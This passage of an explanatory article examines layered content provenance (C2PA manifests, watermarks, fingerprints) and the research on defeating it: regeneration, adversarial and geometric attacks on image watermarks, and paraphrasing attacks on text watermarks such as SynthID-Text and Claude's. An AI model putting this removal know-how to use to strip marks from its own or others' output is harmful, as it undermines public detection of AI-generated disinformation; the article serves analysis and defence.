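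That makes 3 × 5 × 5 = 75 combinations in theory, and Young and colleagues list 60 of them as possible results of attacks and errors. They rate 20 as high confidence, 10 as low and 18 as lowest. In the other 12, the checker can't assert anything about the file's origin.

A third of the combinations give high confidence, but that doesn't mean a third of files do. Young and colleagues expect most files to have no usable result until C2PA is more widespread, and they describe their list as illustrative, not exhaustive.

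Two routes lead to a high-confidence result. One, which accounts for 16 of the 20 combinations, is for the file to have a valid attached manifest and a matching hash. The other layers then make no difference, even when the watermark is undetectable and the fingerprint finds nothing.

The other route starts from the watermark and accounts for the remaining four. The attached manifest is missing or someone has replaced it with one that doesn't match, but the watermark leads to a stored manifest. Microsoft's own summary, *Media Authenticity Methods in Practice*, presents this link as a way to extend high-confidence validation to more images, audio and video.

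According to the table in the study's third appendix, the hash in the stored manifest must match the file in all four combinations, which limits this considerably. The watermark route therefore works for a picture that has lost its manifest but is otherwise intact. If a platform also recompresses the picture, the watermark may still be readable and lead to the right manifest, but the hash fails and the result drops to low confidence. The verdict is then "media modified" if the fingerprint still matches and "indeterminate" if it doesn't.

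The rule is this strict because, according to C2PA's specification, the checker can't tell from a failed hash whether somebody changed the file or the lookup returned the wrong manifest. The specification therefore requires the checker to reject the manifest and forbids using a watermark or fingerprint in place of the hard hash. Young and colleagues add that a small edit can change a picture's meaning without changing its fingerprint. Someone could alter the name on the station sign, for example, and still get a match.

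The study's treatment of fingerprints is harder to justify. When the watermark service is unreachable but a fingerprint leads to a stored manifest whose hash matches the file, the table gives the result the lowest level of confidence and calls for human review, because the result depends on how fine-grained the fingerprints are. But a coarse fingerprint can at worst return the wrong manifest, and then the hash wouldn't match. By the study's reasoning, certainty comes from the signature and the hard hash, so it shouldn't matter how the checker found the manifest.

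### Finding the origin and certifying the file

Linked layers can provide evidence that a picture probably came from a certain generator, along with the original record for comparison. They can also certify that a file is exactly the one the provider signed. Adding a watermark helps much more with identifying the likely source than with certifying the file.

Suppose 1,000 copies of the flooded station file are online. Of these, 300 are untouched, 100 have lost only their manifest, and 600 have lost their manifest and been recompressed. The watermark is readable in 95% of the copies without a manifest, and the manifest store always responds to queries.

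| | Manifest alone | Manifest linked to a watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Copies with a lead to their origin | 300 | 965 |
| Copies that a checker can certify | 300 | 395 |

In this invented example, adding the watermark cuts the share of copies without a lead from 70% to 3.5%, but the share that nobody can certify falls only from 70% to 60.5%. A gap like this appears whenever most copies have been re-encoded. The manifest and the watermark fail to provide a lead for different reasons, but certifying a copy through either one requires comparing it with the same hash. Recompression therefore defeats both routes to certification together, and their beta factor under that operation is 1.

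How much this matters depends on what the checker wants to know. A viewer who wonders whether the flooded station is real mainly needs the lead, because a recompressed AI-generated picture is still AI-generated. A news agency that wants to prove its photograph is unaltered needs certification, because if a lead were enough, a slightly edited copy would inherit the agency's credentials.

C2PA and Microsoft seem to differ on how much to trust a manifest found through a watermark. In its guide to soft bindings (its term for watermarks and fingerprints that help find a manifest), C2PA imagines an artist who uses AI to illustrate a novel with a famous monument destroyed by a flood. Someone posts a screenshot of the picture as news. A reader's browser detects the watermark, retrieves the manifest and flags the picture as AI-generated. Microsoft's scheme would give this result low confidence, because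 a screenshot can't match the original hash.

Young and colleagues recommend that public tools consider showing only high-confidence results, and clearly distinguish any others. They would still give forensic investigators access to the weaker evidence. They worry that people would trust a weak signal too much, for example when a real photograph with one small AI edit carries an AI tool's watermark. But public tools would then withhold the watermark's evidence on recompressed copies, where it contributes most. The European Code, by contrast, calls for providers to keep their marks detectable after recompression and screenshots. When the question is only whether AI was involved, a clearly qualified result seems more useful to the public than no answer.

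Platforms could avoid part of the problem by signing the pictures they re-encode, an option Young and colleagues suggest they explore. The platform would attach a new manifest with a hash of the new file, and include the original manifest as part of the picture's history. Anyone checking the picture could then verify the platform's version, but not the original hash, since C2PA's specification treats the hashes of earlier versions as impossible to validate. They would have to trust the platform to have checked the original and changed nothing important.

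### What the linked layers share

Linking the layers makes recovery possible, but it also makes them depend on the same services. If a watermark and a fingerprint both lead to a stored manifest, neither can recover it while the store is offline, however different their designs are. The table lists the main shared parts.

| Shared part | If it is unavailable | If an attacker compromises it |
|---|---|---|
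| Manifest store | Neither the watermark nor the fingerprint can lead to a manifest. Attached manifests still work. | The attacker can delete records or return the wrong ones, but can't alter a signed manifest without breaking its signature. |
| Signing keys | The provider can't sign new files. Existing manifests still work. | The attacker can sign false manifests that pass every check, whether attached or stored. |
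| List of trusted certificates | A checker can't tell which signers to trust, or relies on an old copy of the list. | False signers pass or genuine ones fail, for attached and stored manifests alike. |
| Watermark decoder | The watermark route closes. A fingerprint lookup may still work. | The attacker can learn to remove or forge the watermark on every file that uses it. |

An outage of the manifest store is a common-cause failure because it blocks both watermark and fingerprint lookups. If the watermark misses 5% of stripped pictures, the fingerprint misses 10%, and the two fail independently, both will miss the same picture 0.5% of the time. If the manifest store is also unreachable 1% of the time, the share of lookups that fail triples to about 1.5%, and better watermarks and fingerprints can't bring it below 1%.

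A checker can try again after a temporary outage, but Young and colleagues warn that someone could deliberately overload a validation service just before a time-sensitive disinformation campaign. Several of their 60 combinations involve a probable timeout, where the checker finds a watermark but no manifest for it. C2PA's interface for these lookups has separate responses for "not found" and "service failure". Checking tools should preserve the difference, because a user who sees only "no credentials found" can't tell whether the record is missing or the service failed.

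The Content Authenticity Initiative points out that a photojournalist concerned about privacy may not want to store anything on a remote server. The manifest then exists only in the file, so if re-encoding strips it, there is no remote copy to recover through the watermark.

Spreading manifests over several independent stores would limit the damage from any one failure. Collomosse and Parsons consider a single store for all the world's images impractical, and propose a distributed ledger that directs each watermark identifier to the right store. The ledger runs on many computers, so it should be hard to take offline, but an error in its software or index could misdirect lookups for every store at once. Young and colleagues call for more research on whether to connect stores centrally or decentralise them. For fingerprint databases, they recommend access controls, logging, attack detection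 and backups.

A stolen signing key does more harm than an outage because it lets the thief exploit both high-confidence routes. The thief can attach a false manifest to a file, and if the store accepts that manifest, a watermark can lead to it too. The certificate's issuer can respond by revoking the certificate, but under C2PA's rules the effect depends on time-stamps. Manifests with a trusted time-stamp from before the revocation stay valid. This protects the provider's genuine files, but forgeries time-stamped before the recorded revocation can also pass, so noticing the theft quickly matters. Revocation invalidates manifests without a time-stamp, whether genuine or false.

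A checker can also miss a revoked certificate. C2PA makes online checks of a signer's certificate optional, because a query can reveal to an observer which file someone is examining. If the checker queries the revocation service and gets no answer, it records a notice but doesn't reject the manifest, so an outage could let a revoked certificate through.

On an ordinary computer, an attacker may be able to use the signing key without stealing it. Young and colleagues explain that a PC's owner can usually modify any program on it, including the one that prepares manifests. Hardware can stop someone from copying the key but does much less to stop an unauthorised program from using it. They conclude that conventional offline devices can't support high-confidence results. They recommend signing in a secure cloud service or, on devices, in a secure enclave, a protected part of the hardware that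 the owner's other programs can't tamper with. The newest version of the C2PA specification lets certificates state how secure the signing environment was, although platforms haven't yet decided how to show this to users.

The list of trusted certificates affects every manifest, wherever the checker found it. C2PA began certifying products and certificate authorities in 2025, and its programme covers revocations and regular updates to the list. Young and colleagues stress that checking sites must keep their copies current. In one of their scenarios, an attacker uses a stolen certificate to sign an AI-generated picture as a camera photograph. A checker updated to reflect the theft can refuse to display the claim, but one with an outdated list may present it as a high-confidence result.

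The two companies' researchers disagree about secrecy for the watermark decoder. Young and colleagues warn that attackers with access to a decoder can use its answers to learn how the watermark works. They would want safeguards such as several watermarks or unique keys before opening one to the public, and they advise providers to have a replacement algorithm ready. Collomosse and Parsons argue that anyone must be able to read the watermark in a browser, so it can't depend on a secret. They accept that people will remove the watermark or copy it to a different picture, and they rely on the fingerprint in the signed manifest to expose copies, though this does nothing about removal.

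Young and colleagues expect advanced adversaries, such as those working for nation states, to be able to undermine signed metadata, watermarks and fingerprints, even in their best current forms. They recommend manifest recovery for investigating incidents involving hobbyists and other unsophisticated adversaries. A capable attacker may not need to break into a shared service, since regeneration requires only a copy of the picture.

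## When regenerating an image or recording defeats several layers

To regenerate the picture of the flooded station, a program turns it into an internal description, usually adds random noise, and has a generative model or decoder build a new picture. The new picture shows the same platform, water and sign, but every pixel is newly generated. A neural codec, a learned compression program, similarly reduces a speech recording to a short code, and its decoder synthesises a new waveform that sounds like the same voice saying the same words.

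Developers train these models to preserve what people notice. Watermark designers put their signals where people don't notice them, so a watermark tends to sit in the part of the picture that the model isn't trained to keep. Like a screenshot, the output is also a new file, without the manifest and unable to match the hard hash. Regeneration can therefore defeat signed metadata and a watermark in one pass, so it is an obvious candidate for a shared cause of failure.

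### A proof about invisible watermarks

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI*, proved that regeneration can remove any watermark that changes the picture only slightly, including those not yet invented. The proof measures this change as Δ, the straight-line distance between the marked picture and the unmarked original, with each picture treated as a list of pixel values.

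Regeneration adds random noise with standard deviation σ to the picture's internal description. The watermark's change may shrink or grow on its way into that description, and L is the factor by which it does so. (If the description is simply the pixels, L is 1.) If the detector has a false-alarm rate of F, then after regeneration

miss rate ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − F) − LΔ/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

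The proof treats detection as deciding which of two overlapping bell curves a single sample came from. The curves correspond to the marked and unmarked versions of the picture after noise is added, and their centres are LΔ/σ standard deviations apart. The generative model receives only the noisy description, so it cannot restore information about the watermark that the noise has hidden. The limit therefore holds for any detector, even one with the secret key.

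With a false-alarm rate of 1%, the formula gives these minimum miss rates:

| Watermark's strength relative to the noise (LΔ/σ) | Minimum miss rate |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 97% |
| 1 | 91% |
| 2 | 63% |
| 3 | 25% |
| 5 | 0.4% |

A provider can move down the table by using a stronger watermark, but this changes the picture more visibly. An attacker can move back up by adding more noise, but the model then has to guess more of the picture. Zhao and colleagues also proved that a model that can restore a noisy unmarked picture will restore the marked version too, with only a somewhat higher chance of failure.

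In a test of four watermarks on 500 photographs and 500 AI-generated pictures, regeneration removed more than 99% of the marks for three of the four and generally kept image quality high. The fourth, StegaStamp, was designed to survive being printed and photographed, and only regeneration with heavy noise removed it. StegaStamp also changes the picture far more than the others do. On a standard measure of closeness to the original, it scored 28.5 decibels on the photographs, while the other three scored between 39 and 42 (higher is closer). This fits the theorem, which says that a mark that changes the picture more takes more noise to remove.

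Two of the three regeneration models in that test were neural image compressors. A website that used such compressors to save space could therefore do similar damage unintentionally.

The proof does not depend on the data being an image. A recording is also a long list of numbers, so the same limit would apply to an inaudible watermark that changes the recording only slightly, as long as the regeneration adds random noise. The theorem does not cover a codec that adds no random noise, although such a codec may still remove the watermark in practice. How well the attack preserves a voice depends on the speech model, and Zhao and colleagues tested only images.

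### A second watermark in the same proof

The theorem already covers a stack of watermarks, because Δ can stand for the total change they make together and the detector can be a program that looks for every one.

If two watermarks change the picture by Δ₁ and Δ₂, the total change is at most Δ₁ + Δ₂. When the changes are perpendicular, for example because the watermarks use different frequencies, the total is √(Δ₁² + Δ₂²). If two such watermarks are equally strong and the noise matches the strength of one, either watermark alone would have a miss rate of at least 91%. Together they are 1.41 times as strong as one, which lowers the minimum miss rate to 82%.

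The multiplication rule gives nearly the same figure, since 0.91 × 0.91 is about 0.83. The second watermark therefore adds roughly as much protection as an independent layer would, but the stack still misses at least four pictures in five. When an attack defeats each layer nine times out of ten, even an independent second layer adds very little protection. The attacker can also cancel the gain by adding 41% more noise.

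Stacking adds less protection when the watermarks differ in strength. If their strengths are 10 and 8, their combined strength is 12.8, so the attacker needs 28% more noise than for the stronger one alone. If they are 10 and 3, the attacker needs only 4% more. The noise needed to defeat such a stack is much closer to the amount needed for the stronger watermark alone than to the sum of the amounts needed for each. Because only the total change matters, the provider could get the same protection against this attack by strengthening a single watermark.

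The theorem gives no useful limit for watermarks that change the picture a lot but leave it plausible. One example is Tree-Ring, which puts its rings in the generator's starting noise. Adding the rings produces a visibly different picture of the same scene, so the marked and unmarked versions aren't close together. Zhao and colleagues found that Tree-Ring resisted their attacks, and recommended that researchers and companies turn to such watermarks, which they call semantic.

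### The impossibility theorem

A broader theorem also covers semantic watermarks. In *Watermarks in the Sand*, Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) call a watermark strong if no attacker with limited computing power can erase it without significantly lowering the content's quality. They proved that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions.

One assumption is that the attacker can judge whether a candidate picture answers the original prompt at least as well as the marked picture. The other is that the attacker can make small random changes that at least sometimes preserve quality. A long enough series of these changes must be able to lead from any good picture to any other without getting stuck in a cycle.

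The attacker then takes a random walk through the good pictures, rejecting any change that lowers the quality. Nothing in the walk depends on the secret key, because the attacker doesn't know it. After enough steps (the mixing time), the current picture is almost independent of the starting picture. The detector then flags it about as often as it flags any picture made without the key, which is its false-alarm rate. Every provider wants that rate to be low, so the attacker's picture will almost always escape detection.

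In the simpler version of the theorem, the attacker succeeds with probability of about half of 1 − F, where F is again the false-alarm rate. The half appears because the assumptions need to hold only for pictures of at least roughly median quality. If they hold more widely, the probability approaches 1 − F. The number of changes the attacker must try is proportional to the mixing time, so the attack is practical only if the mixing time is short, which the theorem doesn't show.

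Zhang and colleagues mainly tested text, but they also ran a small trial on two image watermarks, a classical frequency-based mark called Invisible Watermark and another called Stable Signature. The Invisible Watermark test used 141 marked pictures. The attack raised the average p-value, which is the probability that an unmarked picture would score as high by chance. It rose from about 0.00002 to 0.21 for Invisible Watermark and from about 0.000006 to 0.06 for Stable Signature. Both final averages were above the usual 5% cut-off for detection. GPT-4 judged the attacked pictures slightly worse than the originals, by 0.14 and 0.09 respectively on a scale from −1 to 1.

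They call these image results preliminary because the model that altered the images was only slightly weaker than the one that generated them. An attacker who already has an equally good generator without a watermark doesn't need to remove one.

### Several watermarks count as one scheme

*Watermarks in the Sand* discusses single watermarking schemes, but its definition of a scheme also covers a stack of them. It defines a scheme as any procedure that produces a secret key and a marked generator, together with a detector that uses the key. A provider with three watermarks can treat the three keys as one long key and combine the detectors into one that reports a mark if any of the three does.

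Stacking three watermarks necessarily changes only one quantity in the theorem, the false-alarm rate, which is at most the sum of the three separate rates. If each is 1%, the combined rate is at most 3%, and a picture at the end of a completed walk escapes all three watermarks at least 97% of the time. The mixing time depends on the good pictures and on how the attacker makes changes, not on how many watermarks the provider used. If stacking makes the pictures slightly worse, the attack gets easier, because the replacement has a lower standard to meet.

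So under these assumptions, all the watermarks in one picture share a common cause of failure, with a beta factor close to 1. This holds however different their designs are, even if one is built into the generator and another is added to the finished picture.

How much this matters in practice depends on two assumptions, which *Sandcastles in the Storm* (Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues, 2025) tested on text. To test mixing, the researchers took two responses to the same prompt, altered one step by step, and asked a language model which response the result came from. If the walk had mixed, the model could only have guessed. In 4,555 tests, some after as many as 1,000 word changes, Llama-3.1 identified the right source 98.8% of the time, and two stronger models resolved the rest.

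The attacker's judge of quality was also unreliable. The best automated judge reached an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 77% against human ratings. Across three text watermarks, the attacks removed the mark 26% of the time on average, but the success rate fell to about 10% when people checked whether the altered texts were still as good as the originals.

These results are a serious objection to calling removal inevitable. They don't show that strong watermarks are possible, though, because an attacker doesn't need to complete the walk, only to reach some unmarked version, which may be much closer to the original. The judges were also models from 2024 and early 2025, and Zhang and colleagues expected their assumptions to become easier to satisfy as models improved. Results for small edits to text are also weak evidence about image regeneration, which replaces the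 whole picture at once.

### How current watermarks fare

Designers have improved image watermarks a good deal since the 2023 experiments. *WARP* (Abud, Yakushev and colleagues, 2026), the broadest recent benchmark, tested 32 watermarks against 34 attacks, using 1,000 source pictures from each of two collections. Twenty-six of the watermarks are post-hoc, meaning software adds them to a finished picture, and six are built into the generator. The main measure was the share of marked pictures that each detector still caught with its false-alarm rate set to 0.01%.

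Many of the newer watermarks tolerated moderate JPEG compression, blur and small crops, but regeneration caused the most severe losses. The strongest regeneration attacks pushed the share of wrong bits towards 50%, the rate expected from guessing, for the vast majority of post-hoc watermarks, including ones with very different architectures.

Larger pictures gave only limited protection against regeneration. Across 24 post-hoc watermarks, the average share of wrong bits after regeneration fell from 37% on the smallest pictures to 31% on the largest. Purification attacks, which smooth out small irregularities, lost about half their effect, with the share of wrong bits falling from 17% to 9%. Abud and colleagues explain that the decoder usually shrinks a large picture before reading it, which averages out small disturbances. Regeneration replaces the content, so averaging does much less to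 undo the damage.

Regeneration can make a watermark's identifier unreadable while leaving the watermark detectable. If an unmarked picture yields random bits, a 100-bit watermark needs 69 matching bits to meet a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, so a detector can confirm it with 31 bits wrong. The decoder that Collomosse and Parsons describe for durable credentials can repair only four wrong bits. If regeneration corrupts 5 to 31 bits, a checker can still detect the provider's watermark in the picture of the flooded station but can't read the identifier that links it to the stored manifest.

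Measured quality loss depends on the metric. In WARP, regeneration with a recent image model scored at or near the top on two automatic ratings of how good a picture looks by itself, but a measure of perceptual distance showed that the result differed clearly from the source. For someone spreading a fake, how good the picture looks by itself matters more, unless viewers can compare it with the original.

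Two built-in watermarks, Gaussian Shading and MaXsive, held up much better against regeneration. Like Tree-Ring, both place their signal in the generator's starting noise, so the signal helps shape the scene. Abud and colleagues conclude that providers should use built-in watermarks where possible, because only these reliably survive regeneration. That advice needs qualifying, because even in WARP, METR was generally weak despite being one of the six built-in watermarks.

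Tree-Ring, a semantic watermark, also looks less likely to survive regeneration than it did in 2023. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) describes tests on pictures generated from 100 prompts. After GPT-4o, a widely available general-purpose model, redrew the pictures, the detector still found the watermark in 56% of them.

Post-hoc watermarks also vary in how well they survive regeneration, so knowing that a watermark is post-hoc is a useful warning but doesn't show how vulnerable that particular one is. In *Watermarks Attack Watermarks*, Bulychev, Marchant and Rubinstein (2026) used several kinds of regeneration as baselines for their study of overwriting. Even the strongest baseline, repeated regeneration, only just brought the detection rate for a post-hoc watermark called RoSteALS down to 50%, and it did more than twice as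 much visible damage as overwriting.

### Watermarks that need different attacks

Stacking watermarks makes more sense if the operation that removes one leaves the other intact. *DeMark* (2026), which introduces a new removal attack, sorts earlier ones into distortion, regeneration and adversarial attacks. Distortion attacks make ordinary changes such as cropping and compression. Adversarial attacks search for a small change to the image that makes the detector fail.

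UnMarker (Kassis and Hengartner, 2025) is an adversarial attack with two parts, one that disrupts a picture's fine, high-frequency detail and one that disrupts its smoother, low-frequency structure. It needs no knowledge of the watermark or access to the detector. *Sequential Semantic-Non-Semantic Watermarking* (Iqbal, 2026) tested whether a stack could exploit this division. Each of the 50 test pictures, half everyday scenes and half faces, carried two watermarks: HiDDeN, an early neural-network watermark that uses high frequencies, and StegaStamp, which uses lower ones.

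The table shows the average share of bits that the decoders read correctly when StegaStamp went in first.

| Attack | HiDDeN | StegaStamp |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.7% | 99.3% |
| High-frequency attack only | 65.9% | 98.8% |
| Low-frequency attack only | 89.7% | 58.1% |
| High-frequency, then low-frequency | 61.5% | 61.7% |
| Low-frequency, then high-frequency | 61.1% | 59.4% |

Unmarked pictures would score about 58% for HiDDeN and 51% for StegaStamp. Neither part of UnMarker removed both watermarks on its own, but together they came close. The results were similar when the watermarks were embedded in the opposite order. Here the effort needed to defeat the stack was closer to the sum of the efforts needed for each watermark than to the larger of the two.

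The second, low-frequency attack was also slow and reduced image quality. It took three to four hours for 50 pictures, or about four to five minutes each, and visibly distorted some faces even when the automatic measure of perceptual change stayed low. *DeMark* also criticises UnMarker for noticeable quality loss and gives a running time of up to five minutes per picture. Stressing these faults helps the case for DeMark, a rival method, but Iqbal observed much the same.

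The sample was small, and Iqbal reports average bit accuracy, not how many pictures lost both marks, so readers can't calculate a conditional miss rate. Some pictures also kept traces of a watermark after both attacks. More importantly, the experiment didn't include regeneration. The two watermarks need different adversarial attacks, but both are post-hoc, and regeneration strong enough to remove StegaStamp would probably also remove HiDDeN, which is more fragile. A stack can therefore have a low beta factor for one class of attack and a high one for another.

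Geometric attacks defeat a different set of watermarks. In WARP, many otherwise robust watermarks failed when the attacker rotated the picture by 30 degrees, because the decoder could no longer locate each bit. DWSF, MaskWM and DFT Circle, three post-hoc watermarks that can correct for rotation, did better.

Tree-Ring, the watermark that Zhao and colleagues found most promising against regeneration, is also sensitive to position. Abud and colleagues report that the winners of a watermark-removal challenge at NeurIPS 2024, a large AI conference, suggested that shifting a picture by a few pixels, which is much simpler than regenerating it, can remove the watermark. In the comparison with GPT-4o, a version of UnMarker that also cropped the picture slightly left Tree-Ring detectable in only 18% of pictures.

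Putting these results together gives a rough map of which watermarks share a weakness:

| Class of operation | Tends to defeat | Tends to spare |
|---|---|---|
| Regeneration | Most post-hoc watermarks | Gaussian Shading and MaXsive |
| Rotation, shifting or cropping | Watermarks that can't realign the picture, and Tree-Ring | DWSF, MaskWM and DFT Circle |
| High-frequency disruption | HiDDeN | StegaStamp |
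| Low-frequency disruption | StegaStamp | HiDDeN, in part |

A provider that wants two watermarks with separate weaknesses could choose one from the right-hand column of the first row and one from the same column of the second row. Regeneration would then tend to leave one watermark readable, and rotation would tend to leave the other. An attacker might still defeat both by regenerating the picture and then rotating it. WARP doesn't report how often such a pair would fail together, so the combination would need testing before a provider relied on it.

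Another WARP result suggests that watermarks with very different architectures may share a weakness. One adversarial attack had little effect on most of them at low strength. As the attack grew stronger, nearly all of them fell to chance level within a narrow range of visible damage. The clear exception was DCT CAISS, a classical method that spreads its signal over many frequencies.

Keeping the choice of watermarks secret gives limited protection. Bulychev and colleagues point out that in the NeurIPS challenge, attacks that used knowledge of the watermarking method removed watermarks more effectively than attacks that didn't. They then trained a classifier that identified the method from the picture alone with 88% to 95% accuracy. The classifier had to recognise single watermarks, and a stack might be harder to identify.

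### Whether the fingerprint survives

A fingerprint stays in the provider's database after regeneration. Regeneration can prevent a match only by making the new picture look too different from the original, but the attacker usually wants to keep the look.

*Watermarks in the Sand* doesn't formally cover fingerprints, because its definition of a watermark requires a detector with a key that exists before the picture does, while a fingerprint database is built from the pictures themselves. But its reasoning partly applies to fingerprints too. After a completed random walk, the picture resembles the starting picture no more than any other good answer to the same prompt would, so a fingerprint lookup would fail along with the watermarks.

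By that point, however, the attacker has a different picture. The theorem allows this because it requires only that the new image be as good a response to the prompt as the original. The replacement may be enough for an attacker who wants any convincing image of a flooded station, but one who wants to pass off a particular image, perhaps because it is already circulating, has to stop much earlier.

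Experiments by Harel-Canada and colleagues give some indirect evidence that a layer that compares content with a record can survive heavy editing. Their altered texts remained traceable to their sources after hundreds of edits, but the language model that matched them had only two candidates to choose from. A real registry may hold many millions of items, and a provider needs a comparison that takes little compute and rarely produces a false match.

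The proof by Zhao and colleagues is more favourable to fingerprints because it guarantees that the regenerated picture stays close to the original in pixel values, provided the model is good at removing noise. A simple fingerprint that compares the brightness of neighbouring squares should mostly survive a faithful reconstruction, although it could change where two squares are almost equally bright. Heavier regeneration that moves the train or redraws the roof would change much more of it.

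A regenerated image can look good without closely matching the original, and an attacker can exploit that difference. WARP's regenerated pictures did very well on quality but less well on similarity to the originals, so it would be unsafe to assume that their fingerprints still matched. None of the removal experiments by Zhao, Abud, Iqbal, Bulychev and their colleagues measured all four of signed metadata, a watermark, a fingerprint and a passive detector on the same regenerated files. Several of them report perceptual distance, but that can't substitute for a fingerprint's miss rate, because the result of a lookup depends on the particular hash, the matching threshold and the size of the database.

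The effect of regeneration on passive detectors is harder to predict. Regeneration passes the picture through a generative model, which may leave its own traces, so a detector might still classify the flooded station as synthetic. It might also classify a real photograph as synthetic if somebody had regenerated it to improve its quality. The theorem doesn't cover these detectors, because Zhang and colleagues excluded detectors without a random key. They add that such detectors can't guarantee error rates, since attackers can adapt their output to evade detection.

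Even without a joint test, the separate miss rates would give a fairly close estimate of the stack's miss rate in this case. Suppose regeneration makes the watermark miss 95% of pictures and the fingerprint miss 20%. Both layers must then miss between 15% and 20% of the pictures, however much their misses overlap. When one layer nearly always fails, the stack's miss rate is close to the other layer's. For a provider with a post-hoc watermark, the most useful missing measurement is therefore the fingerprint's miss rate on regenerated pictures, at several strengths of regeneration.

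Even if a fingerprint survives, it only suggests where the picture came from and can't certify the copy. Young and colleagues also warn of significant costs in fingerprinting at scale, and see its main value in manual forensic work on high-risk cases. An investigator might use a fingerprint to trace the regenerated image of the station back to its generator.

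## Paraphrasing and the layers available for text

Text pasted from a chat window carries no metadata, so the watermark is often the only mark on the flood paragraph once somebody has posted it. A paraphrase replaces the words that carry the watermark but keeps the meaning, which is what a forger needs. It can also change the verbal habits that passive detectors look for and the exact wording that a log would match. Paraphrasing therefore takes little effort and might defeat every layer available for text.

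### How replacing words lowers the score

In the earlier red-green example, 65% of the flood paragraph's tokens were green, where chance would give 50%. At that proportion, the detection score for a text of T tokens is

z = (0.65T − 0.5T) / (√T / 2) = 0.3√T

The score is 5.2 at 300 tokens, 7.3 at 600 and 10.4 at 1,200.

Suppose an editor who doesn't have the key replaces a share r of the tokens, scattered evenly through the text. About half of the new tokens will be green by chance, so the excess of green shrinks. How fast it shrinks depends on how the scheme chooses its green list. Tamim and Khan (2026), in *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, describe two versions. Unigram uses one fixed list for the whole text. KGW, the original scheme, derives a new list from the preceding token, so replacing one token also spoils the check on the next. Other schemes use several preceding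 tokens. If the list depends on h of them, a token still counts towards the watermark only if it and those h tokens are all unchanged, and

z = 0.3 (1 − r)^(h+1) √T

The table gives the score for the 300-token paragraph.

| Tokens replaced | Fixed list | List depends on one preceding token | List depends on four preceding tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| 10% | 4.7 | 4.2 | 3.1 |
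| 20% | 4.2 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 40% | 3.1 | 1.9 | 0.4 |

With a threshold of 4, the watermark with a fixed list can still be detected after one token in five is replaced, while the one with a list based on four tokens fails at one in ten. But a fixed list is easier to learn. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *From Trade-off to Synergy*, warn that statistical analysis of Unigram's output could reveal which tokens are green.

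Longer texts can make up for some of the damage. With 40% of tokens replaced, the score reaches 4 at about 1,400 tokens if the list is based on one preceding token, but at about 29,000 if it is based on four. Real paraphrases also leave some phrases whole. The survey *Decoding the AI Pen* (2024) reports that long paraphrases tend to keep enough of the original wording for confident detection, and that human writers struggle to remove a watermark from texts of more than 1,000 words.

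### SynthID-Text

SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2024, puts the signal in the random draw that picks each token. A keyed function labels every candidate token green or red. The program draws two candidates using the model's probabilities and keeps the green one, or picks at random if both have the same colour. The program then pairs the tokens it kept in further rounds, each with new labels, until one token remains. Averaged over all possible keys, every token keeps the probability the model gave it, so researchers call the method distortion-free.

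Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *More Haste, Less Speed*, give the expected share of green tokens in a single round as

3/4 − 1/4 × (sum of the squared probabilities of all candidates)

If the two draws produce different tokens, at least one is green three times in four, and if they produce the same token, it is green half the time. The chance of drawing the same token twice is the sum of the squared token probabilities. When "overcast" and "grey" are equally likely, the sum is 0.5 and the expected green share is 62.5%. When only one word fits, the sum is 1 and the expected share is 50%, so there is no signal.

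The detector adds up the green labels over all the rounds, and Chen and colleagues used 30. If every round had the same green share, this would give a score √30, or about 5.5, times higher than a single round would. Later rounds contribute less, however, because each round narrows the model's remaining choices.

### Claude's watermark

Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text for its Claude models. Its *How Claude's text watermark works* (August 2026) explains that when several words would be suitable, the key and a few preceding words determine the choice instead of an ordinary random number. A detector with the key can then estimate how likely it is that Claude wrote part of a text. It can't identify the user or determine whether another company's model wrote the text.

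The watermark is sparse where Claude has little choice of words, as in factual statements and most code. If a reporter asks Claude to correct only the grammar of an article, only the corrections can carry the watermark, and there may be too few of them to detect. A translation by Claude carries the watermark because Claude chooses every word.

According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the watermark applies worldwide in the company's own apps and programming interface, and to Claude on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services. Supported models range from Opus 3 to the newest, such as Claude Fable 5.2. On six older models, including Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, the text may not reliably carry the watermark if a developer changes the settings that control randomness in word choice. The watermark may also be undetectable in very short passages, or after someone has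 heavily edited, paraphrased or translated the text or mixed it into other writing. Neither document gives a detection rate for any of these cases.

Southern (2026), in *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In*, reported in October that OpenAI would watermark text from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in the EU, and that the company's own tests show editing can weaken the mark.

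Most readers can't check for Claude's watermark because Anthropic's detector is in private preview for regulators, police, media, fact-checkers, researchers, educational organisations and some others. Scott Aaronson, who proposed this family of watermarks in 2022, is "disappointed" at the lack of effective detection tools for the public (Byrne, 2026, *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise*).

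Restricting access to a detector has a security benefit, because anyone who can query it can keep rewriting a text until it passes. *OpenMarkX* (2025) measured how much such access helps an attacker. With the false-alarm rate set to 1%, detectors for two watermarks caught 25% and 32% of texts after one paraphrase by a small language model. When the attacker had the key or the detector and chose the best of eight rewrites, the detection rates fell to 0% and 3%. Even without access, three rounds of paraphrasing cut them to 12% and 17%, so restricting access slows removal but doesn't prevent it.

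### What a paraphrase does to watermarks

Chen and colleagues tested SynthID-Text on 250-token passages from a small Llama model, at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. One of their attacks used DIPPER, an 11-billion-parameter paraphrasing model that can reword and reorder whole paragraphs.

| Change to the text | Share of texts still detected |
|---|---|
| None | 93.8% |
| Random replacement of tokens | 81.1% |
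| Translation into another language and back | 51.8% |
| Rephrasing by a GPT model | 12.7% |
| Paraphrasing by DIPPER | 8.7% |

Other measurements vary with the paraphraser and the threshold. Tamim and Khan cite WaterPark, a benchmark of ten watermarks, in which moderate paraphrasing cut SynthID-Text's detection rate from 99.8% to 49.8%. One pass through ChatGPT lowered the detection rate of every watermark in the benchmark to below 30%.

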